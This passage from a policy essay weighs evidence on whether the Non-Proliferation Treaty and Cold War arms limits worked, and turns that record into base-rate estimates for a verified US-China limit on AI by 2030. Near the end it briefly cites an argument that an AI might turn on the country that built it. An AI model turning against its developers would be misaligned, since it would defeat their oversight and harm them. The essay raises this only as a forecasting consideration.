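The dates when countries got the bomb are more informative. Six countries got it in the 25 years before the treaty took effect, about one every four years. India, Pakistan, South Africa (which later dismantled its weapons) and North Korea have built one in the 56 years since, or one every 14 years. The first three were outside the treaty when they built theirs, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. This could mean that the inspections worked, since North Korea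 needed to end them, or that the treaty cannot stop a government that is determined enough.

Inspectors have also missed secret nuclear work. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and might have been less than a year from a test. Some of the work took place next to buildings the IAEA was inspecting. The agency had been checking whether countries' declarations were correct. It now also tries to check whether they are complete, and by 2021 a total of 133 countries had concluded a protocol that gives it more access. Even so, it largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

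AI inspectors would have the same two jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find afterwards.

#### An estimate of the treaty's effect

A country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses nothing by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so members might be less likely to build them even if the treaty had no effect. The statistical debate is about this selection effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 statistical studies of treaty membership and proliferation published by 2016. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

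In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join the NPT. Their data has one observation per country per year. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty based on its known characteristics, used this estimate and other variables to match members with similar non-members, and ran a regression on the matched sample. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they found that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

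That is a fall of 83%. If those were the yearly chances of starting a programme and each year were independent, about 50% of non-members would start one within ten years, compared with 11% of members.

#### Critics and later studies

CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any study of this type can settle the question. A government that wants a bomb has strong reasons to hide that, so two countries that look alike in the data may have different intentions.

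Hidden selection could explain the whole result only if treaty members were much less likely than matched non-members to want a bomb. Suppose the treaty has no effect, all the non-members in the matched sample secretly want a bomb, and any country that wants one has a 6.65% chance of pursuing it each year. To produce the members' rate of 1.14%, only 17% of them could want a bomb (1.14 / 6.65). Matching seems unlikely to miss a difference that large, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's own checks suggest that only a big omission would reverse their finding. A smaller omission could still account for a good part of the 83%.

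More broadly, statistical models do not predict proliferation well. In 2016 the political scientist Mark Bell tested 31 variables from earlier studies and found that none consistently explained or predicted which countries sought nuclear weapons. He added that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree with him. They prefer a political explanation, in which leaders who want to open their economies give up nuclear ambitions because a bomb would drive away trade and investment.

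Others credit American power. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, argues that the United States generally kept its allies from building bombs by pressuring and reassuring them. His earlier work found that the threat of sanctions mattered most, because countries that feared them never started a programme. The sanctions that the United States imposed usually failed because the governments they targeted had already decided to endure them. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, add that countries could more easily evade pressure to join the treaty while two superpowers were competing, and that non-proliferation grew much stronger after the Cold War.

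These explanations overlap with the treaty, because American officials could use IAEA reports to decide whom to threaten. Jeffrey Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) argues that states join when they see signs that others will comply, so a treaty that works attracts more members. Kaplow's statistical tests indicate that the treaty slowed proliferation, according to political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's review in the publisher's description of the book. The tests also suggest that the treaty encouraged members to acquire the technology for a bomb without building one.

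The treaty probably did restrain some members, though by less than 83%. For a US-China race, it matters more that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty to stop other countries from catching up. Meanwhile, they added thousands of warheads to their own arsenals. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences quotes the scholar Hedley Bull, who thought the accords of the period protected the two superpowers' shared interest in "the existing distribution of power". The United States and China could likewise agree to keep advanced AI away from everyone else and continue racing each other.

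### Turning the record into a forecast

To find a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble a US-China limit on AI, then count how often they led to agreement and how often the agreements worked. Solingen and Malnight warn that proliferation scholars disagree widely about the right "universe of cases", and that a bigger set can make the answer worse if it mixes dissimilar cases. The estimate below uses one narrow set and one broad one.

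#### How often rivals agree to a limit

The narrow set contains only the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Both had the bomb from 1949, and they signed their first verified limits in 1972, so there was one first agreement in 23 years. (Counting later deals as well makes little difference. Leaving out treaties that never took effect, the two sides signed verified limits in 1972, 1987, 1991 and 2010, or about one every 19 years.)

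The broad set adds six other rivalries in which two powers built the same major weapon. The set consists of well-known cases and is not exhaustive.

| Rivalry | Period without a limit | Years | Ended in a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, battleships | 1898–1914 | 16 | No |
| United States and Japan, battleships | 1916–1922 | 6 | Yes |
| United States and Soviet Union, nuclear | 1949–1972 | 23 | Yes |
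| United States and China, nuclear | 1964–2026 | 62 | No |
| Soviet Union and China, nuclear | 1964–1991 | 27 | No |
| India and China, nuclear | 1974–2026 | 52 | No |
| India and Pakistan, nuclear | 1998–2026 | 28 | No |

The broad set has two limits in seven rivalries and 214 years, or 0.9% a year, compared with 4.3% a year in the narrow set. The agreement question for 2030 requires a limit to be in effect on 1 January 2030, about three years away. The chance of a first limit by then is 12% at the narrow set's rate (1 − (22/23)³) and 3% at the broad set's (1 − (212/214)³).

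Both estimates depend on debatable choices. The US-Soviet rivalry is the obvious comparison partly because its treaties are famous, which biases the narrow estimate upward. The broad set treats the India-Pakistan rivalry as just as relevant as the US-Soviet one. Some of its rivalries overlap, so it holds less information than 214 years suggests. It also counts the Washington Naval Treaty as a verified limit, which is generous because nobody inspected the ships. If the rivalry behind that treaty counts as 25 years without a verified limit, ending with the attack on Pearl Harbor, the broad estimate falls from 3% to about 1%.

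The United States and China are also on the list, having gone 62 years without a nuclear limit between them. Because something that has never happened may still be possible, a common method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives a 1 in 64 chance of a limit each year, or just under 5% over three years. But for most of those 62 years, China's arsenal was so much smaller than the American one that the two governments had little to negotiate about, whereas in AI they are close.

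#### How often a limit lowers the race

The narrow set contains five treaties: the 1972 missile freeze, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I and New START. Only the INF Treaty clearly reduced arms racing, so a strict count is one in five. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START probably reduced it a little, so a generous count is three in five.

The broad set adds the Washington Naval Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT. The Washington treaty passes the strict test because it limited battleships. The Chemical Weapons Convention passes only the generous test, because the two main owners of chemical weapons had already decided to cut their stockpiles. The NPT fails both because it did not limit the arms race between the superpowers. In total, two of the eight treaties pass the strict test and five pass the generous one. The Biological Weapons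 Convention is excluded because it had no verification.

The illustrative chance of a race, P(R), used earlier for a world without an agreement was 80%. If we use the midpoint of the strict and generous counts, and assume that a treaty that lowered a race would have prevented one, an agreement would cut P(R) by 32 percentage points in the narrow set (40% of 80) and 35 in the broad set (44% of 80).

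These figures still need an adjustment for selection, since governments often sign limits when relations are improving or money is short. Nobody knows how large the adjustment should be. Halving the effect, again for illustration, gives the following.

| | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a verified limit by 2030 | 12% | 3% |
| Treaties that lowered a race | 20–60% | 25–63% |
| Cut in P(R) if there is a limit | 16 points | 18 points |
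| Cut in the overall chance of a race | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |

The bottom row is the product of the first and third rows. The two results differ by a factor of four, almost entirely because of the chance of reaching a limit. The estimates of how well a limit works are close, partly because both sets include the same five treaties.

Using the NPT as evidence gives a much larger effect. If a verified AI limit reduced racing as much as Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate that NPT membership reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, P(R) would fall from 80% to about 14%. But most NPT members were not racing for the bomb, and many had a superpower threatening or protecting them, which no other country could do to the United States and China.

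#### What range the record can support

For a verified limit, the strict count in the narrow set gives a cut of 8 points after halving, and the generous count in the broad set gives 25. A range of about 5 to 25 points is defensible, but most forecasters should probably stay in the lower half, because the race question proposed for 2030 is about military spending and testing. A cap on training runs would not limit either, much as the 1972 freeze did not limit warheads. Someone who attributes the whole effect to selection could argue for zero, but would have to explain why the United States and Russia went back to intermediate-range missiles so soon after the INF Treaty ended.

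A figure above 25 points would need a reason specific to AI, such as Kokotajlo's argument that an AI might turn on the country that built it. If both governments came to believe that, they would have less reason to cheat than any of the navies or missile forces did.

The record suggests that a weak accord (a dialogue, a hotline or an unverified norm) changes the odds of an arms race by no more than about five percentage points in either direction, with a central estimate near zero. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme as it signed a ban. It also ended the unverified pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 by resuming tests in September 1961, and within two months it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. The best counterexample is the uninspected withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons that began in 1991, but the Cold War was nearly over by then. A hotline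 might still prevent a war, even if it doesn't slow a race.
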